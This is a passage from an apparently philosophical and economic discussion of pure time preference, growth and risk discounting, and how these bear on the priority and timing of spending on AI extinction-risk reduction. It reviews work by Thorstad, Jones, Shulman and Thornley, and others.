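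Beard and Kaczmarek illustrate this with two collapsed mineshafts, A and B, and a tunnel that people can use only to go from A to B. You are in shaft A and can rescue one miner in either shaft. They think you should give more weight to the miners in A, because those in B can also hope for help from people already there. If everyone gave all the miners equal weight, those in B would receive more care than those in A.

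An obvious problem is that future people might not help one another. If we knew they would leave one another trapped, it is unclear whether we would still have a stronger reason to help people in the present. Beard and Kaczmarek acknowledge this problem in a footnote and leave it for another paper. It is especially pressing in the case of extinction, since nobody would be left to put things right.

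But they don't think their view threatens work on preventing extinction. They say a pure time preference would only slightly weaken our obligation to prevent it, and would weaken other long-term aims much more. One such aim is to colonize space as fast as possible, on the grounds that every delay wastes so many potential lives. Someone who discounts the future has less reason to rush towards advanced technology, and that rush causes many of the dangers.

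This is plausible if the weight on future people levels off. But Beard and Kaczmarek also suggest judging sacrifices for the future against the long-term interest rate, which compounds. At 2%, a benefit in a thousand years would have to be about 400 million times as large as the sacrifice to pass this test. A million-year future would count for only about fifty years' worth of well-being. Losing that much would still make extinction a disaster, but the far future would no longer dominate the comparison with bednets. So Beard and Kaczmarek can't consistently accept this test and hold that the reduction is "relatively small and unimportant".

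Beard and Kaczmarek cite Kelleher on how economists and philosophers have misunderstood each other, and thank him for comments. They do not use Kelleher's argument against the step from axiological to deontic longtermism, and nor do Lloyd or Mogensen (in the kinship paper).

### Harm done and disaster not prevented

Nobody caused the volcano that threatens future generations in Kelleher's example, whereas people now alive are building the AI systems that longtermists worry about. Lloyd lists the economists William Cline and Partha Dasgupta among those who distinguish the duty to relieve suffering from the duty not to inflict it. Mogensen notes that Dasgupta thinks our responsibility for inequality between generations should affect how we evaluate climate policy.

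Cline and Dasgupta were writing about climate change, but it seems fair to extend their reasoning to AI. We may be entitled to refuse to make a huge sacrifice to stop a volcano, but a company that has to delay a dangerous product is only giving up something it had no right to do. If so, a prerogative gives much less protection to the people creating the risk.

The duty not to cause harm still offers some protection to everyone else. A donor choosing between malaria and AI safety hasn't endangered anybody, and the duty doesn't determine where they should give. It applies more directly to AI developers, and to governments deciding what to let them build.

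The duty not to kill might also weaken with distance in time. Lloyd reports that some people think it weakens faster than the duty to save does, but leaves the question open. This would make little difference for a catastrophe in the next few decades.

A bigger difficulty is that, on most ordinary accounts of harm, you can't harm someone who never exists. Extinction kills the people who are alive when it happens, but the trillions who might have lived later never exist. The duty not to inflict harm therefore gives AI developers a powerful reason to avoid a catastrophe, but mostly for the sake of people who are alive now or soon will be, so it supports AI safety without relying on longtermism.

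## Growth, uncertainty and the priority of AI extinction risk

Someone with no pure time preference can still discount the future heavily, because future people may be richer than us or may never exist. These two reasons have very different consequences for work to prevent extinction.

### Richer descendants

If η is 1.5 and consumption grows at 2% a year, the growth term in the Ramsey formula is 3%, and an extra dollar in a hundred years is worth about 5 cents today. People would be about seven times as rich by then, so one more dollar would make little difference to them.

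It doesn't follow that their lives are worth 5% of ours. The growth term measures what a dollar adds to the life of someone who will exist anyway, whereas extinction would prevent that person from existing. In *Discounting for Public Policy*, a survey of the economics of discounting, Greaves (2017) explains that the Ramsey formula applies to small changes around a given path of consumption, and that the standard framework takes the size of the population as fixed. Comparing a populated future with an empty one goes beyond both limits. Making that comparison with the same sum requires accepting total utilitarianism about population size, a separate and very controversial position.

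Pricing lives in dollars doesn't bring the discount back, at least if we do it consistently. With η at 1.5, a person seven times as rich would give up about twenty times as many dollars for the same gain in well-being. The dollar price of well-being therefore rises as fast as the value of a dollar falls, so the two cancel.

If our descendants will be poorer than us, the growth term is negative. If consumption falls by 1% a year, then with the same η, a dollar in a hundred years is worth about $4.50 today. This could matter for disasters that don't cause extinction, because stored food might reach survivors far poorer than the people who paid for it. Greaves makes a similar point about climate change. Even if the average person gets richer, the people who benefit from cutting emissions may be barely richer than those who bear the cost.

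### Descendants who may not exist

Nicholas Stern's consumption discount rate of 1.4% combines growth of 1.3%, an η of 1 and a δ of 0.1% for the risk of extinction. That risk compounds to about 10% over a century. Kelleher's 2017 paper sets this kind of discounting aside because such discounting doesn't give a benefit less weight merely because of when it occurs.

Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, defends including such risks in δ under two conditions. The event's probability must come from outside the model, and its aftermath must be equally good or bad whichever policy we choose. In a climate model, an asteroid that nobody can deflect meets both conditions. A plague can fail the second, because the number of deaths depends on population size, which earlier policies affect.

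The justification is expected value. If there is a 10% chance that humanity will be extinct by 2100 under either of two policies, the extinction scenario adds the same amount to the expected value of both. We can therefore compare the policies by dropping that scenario and multiplying the benefits in 2100 by 0.9, without deciding how bad extinction is.

Derek Parfit objected that it is abhorrent to discount people's well-being just because they live later. Mintz-Woo replies that this discount rate, δ, reflects only the chance that our policies will make no difference to them. He compares it to a coin toss that pays £10 for heads and nothing for tails, which is worth £5 beforehand although nobody will ever receive £5. Parfit also objected that such a rate misrepresents our moral view by treating later harms as less important when they are only less likely. Mintz-Woo answers that δ only tells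 us how to weight costs and benefits when we decide, and that a harm can count for less now without being any less bad when it happens. John Broome would prefer to list every scenario with its probability. Mintz-Woo accepts that this would be ideal and would give the same answer, but thinks a discount rate is easier to work with.

Mintz-Woo also hopes that a probability-based discount rate will keep our obligations to future people from being too demanding. He disagrees with the philosopher Tarsney, who argues that worries about excessive demands can't justify discounting future people, because they would equally justify discounting the distant poor. Mintz-Woo's hope looks optimistic at Stern's rate. In the simple savings model used earlier, with η at 2 and a 5% return, Stern's δ of 0.1% lowers the required savings rate only from 50% to 49%.

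AI safety work fails Mintz-Woo's first condition, because its purpose is to change the probability of extinction. If a modeller includes AI risk in δ and then holds δ fixed, even a program that eliminated the risk would appear to achieve nothing. AI risk has to go into the model itself, leaving δ to cover only hazards the policy can't affect.

### What it is worth to remove a risk

Suppose that the world produces one unit of well-being in each year it survives, and that every year has the same hazard rate, h. The chance of surviving this year is 1 − h, the chance of surviving this year and next is (1 − h)², and so on. The expected value of the future is:

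(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + … = (1 − h)/h

If we remove this year's hazard and leave later years unchanged, the total rises to 1/h. The gain is 1/h − (1 − h)/h, which is exactly 1. Making this year perfectly safe is therefore worth one year of the world's well-being, whether the hazard rate is 0.1% or 10%. A higher rate means more risk to remove, but it also shortens the expected future we would save.

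The philosopher David Thorstad does this calculation by the century in *High Risk, Low Reward*. Cutting this century's risk by some fraction is worth that fraction of one century's value, however high the risk is, which is a lot but not astronomical. The paper argues that pessimism about extinction risk therefore weakens the case for giving it overwhelming priority, contrary to what most people would expect.

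On Greaves and MacAskill's Earthbound figures, $100 spent on AI safety is worth about 100 lives. If humanity faces a constant 20% risk of extinction per century, that falls to about 0.05 lives. This is still twice as much good as $100 spent on malaria bednets would do, down from 4,000 times as much.

One reply is that the risk may not stay constant. We may be living through an unusually dangerous "time of perils", and humanity will be much safer if it gets through. Harris, in *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper for the Global Priorities Institute, says this keeps the stakes astronomical only if the dangerous period lasts less than 50 centuries and the risk then falls below 1% per century. These limits are very loose. At a risk of 20% per century, the chance of surviving 50 centuries is about 1 in 70,000, so the period needs to be much shorter.

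Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. But the forum post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* points out that his conclusion requires near-certainty that it won't. Say we are 99% confident that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, and give a 1% chance to its falling to 0.01% after this century. Making this century safe is then worth about 21 centuries of well-being instead of one, and nearly all of that value comes from the unlikely scenario. Whether such unlikely scenarios should decide what we do is a separate question.

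Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, suggests that even a constant risk might be far lower than Stern assumed, citing the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that Stern overstated it at least tenfold. A lower risk makes a policy more valuable if the policy removes a fixed number of percentage points, because each point is worth more when the future is longer, but not if it removes a fixed fraction of the risk.

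Pure time preference would undermine the time-of-perils reply. A δ of 1% caps the value of the whole future at about 100 years of present well-being, so removing a 20% risk can't be worth more than about 20 such years, however safe later centuries turn out to be.

### An AI example

The next table combines the two kinds of discounting, with constant annual well-being and a constant background hazard of 0.1% that AI policy can't change. The values are in years of the world's present well-being.

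| Part of the future | δ = 0 | δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| First 40 years | 39 | 32 |
| Years 40 to 1,000 | 593 | 59 |
| After year 1,000 | 368 | 0.002 |
| Total | 1,000 | 91 |

When δ is zero, 96% of the expected value comes after year 40 and 37% after year 1,000. When δ is 1%, 64% still comes after year 40, but almost none comes after year 1,000.

Suppose that a safety program lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe in the near future by one percentage point. The program is worth ten years of the world's well-being if δ is zero, but only about eleven months if δ is 1%. However, the first forty years, which is very roughly how long people alive today have left, lose only about a sixth of their value.

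Anyone who is unsure which column to use shouldn't just average the two rates. A δ of 0.5% would make the future worth 167 years, whereas averaging the two totals gives 545. This illustrates the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that uncertainty about the right discount rate pushes the effective rate for the distant future towards the lowest candidate. Greaves reports that the economist Christian Gollier got the opposite result by averaging future values instead of present ones, though most participants in the debate now think that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct. Greaves also says that people disagree about whether to treat moral uncertainty this way, and that the literature on discounting has barely explored the question.

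### Does AI safety need the far future?

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to justify spending on AI safety without giving weight to future generations. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head (about $85,000). If spending could eliminate the whole risk, this would justify spending around 6% of GDP a year for twenty years.

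Jones then builds a model in which people choose how much to spend before a single moment of danger ten years away. In the baseline case:

- the risk of extinction is 1% without any spending
- spending can eliminate at most half of that risk
- a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part
- people discount their own future well-being by about 1% a year

Jones concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations, it is zero, mostly because the risk is low or hard to reduce.

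The baseline result doesn't fit its own assumptions, though. A full year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. Even the first dollars, which do the most good, return only about 40 cents each. The March 2025 version of the model gets to 15.8% because it gives the spending credit for ten years of risk reduction, but sets this against the cost of only one year. If we solve the same equations with all ten years of costs included, the answers change a lot:

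| Case | Model as written, share of GDP per year | With ten years of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk (baseline) | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| 1% risk, also counting as many future people as are alive now | 29.5% | about 5% |
| 5% risk | about 33% | about 8% |

The simulation average must be too high for the same reason. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending is worthwhile for the sake of present people alone once the risk exceeds roughly 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. His main conclusion holds at those estimates, but at his own deliberately cautious 1% it holds only if we give some weight to future people or can reduce the risk more cheaply than in the baseline.

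Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, assume that there are much cheaper ways to reduce risk. They consider a package of American measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They think it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That is about twenty times as much risk reduction per dollar as in Jones's baseline.

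The package saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million per life, a low official value. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a standard cost-benefit test even if future generations count for nothing. They expect a larger reduction than this calculation assumes, 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

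Their discount rate is far higher than any δ that philosophers argue about, but it only halves the benefits, because the deaths to be prevented are at most ten years away.

Most of the money in the package is for biodefense. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion, and the paper doesn't test that part separately. On the same assumptions, the benefits to Americans alive today would cover the $10 billion if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000. It's hard to be confident either way about whether it would.

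Shulman and Thornley don't think governments should go further and act on strong longtermism. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots", because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as cutting Social Security to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies. Voters would reject this. They also argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. The exception is refuges to help civilization recover, which do little for people alive now. They think governments should fund these to the extent that citizens are willing to pay.

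However, spending on AI safety can pass a government's cost-benefit test much more easily than it can beat the best charities. A 0.1-point reduction saves five million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. That is well worth paying for an agency that values a life at $7 million, but bednets save a life for about $4,000. Even on Greaves and MacAskill's more favorable guess about AI safety, saving a present life costs about $12,500. A government can therefore justify spending on AI safety without appealing to the far future, but on these figures a donor who cares only about people alive today should still buy bednets.

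### When to build it

Discounting also affects how quickly we should develop advanced AI. In Growiec and Prettner (2025), *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner with a 3% discount rate decides whether to build an AI that would raise economic growth to 30% a year. The planner should build it only if the immediate, one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. The threshold is this low because, with η at 1.5, well-being levels off as people get richer, so no amount of wealth can make up for more than a small risk of extinction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a similar result from Jones's earlier work, in which explosive growth justifies the risk only if η is close to 1 or AI greatly extends people's lives.

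Growiec and Prettner also find that if nobody can stop AI development, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid catastrophe, even with the low risk estimates they associate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Unlike Jones's baseline, the calculation isn't purely selfish, because their planner cares about all future years. But the planner discounts well-being at 3% a year, so well-being a century away counts for only about 5% as much as well-being now, and the result doesn't depend on the very distant future.

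More recent work addresses the pace of AI development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites Jones alongside new papers on setting deadlines for development and on how competition for prizes affects its speed.

Extending the earlier example shows why δ matters for a pause. Suppose advanced AI would double the world's yearly well-being, and waiting a year would make it safer. The delay means losing one year of the extra well-being. With δ at zero, the doubled future is worth 2,000 years of present well-being, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.05 percentage points. With δ at 1%, it has to lower the risk by about 0.55 points. For someone who counts only the next forty years, without discounting them, the threshold is about 1.3 points.
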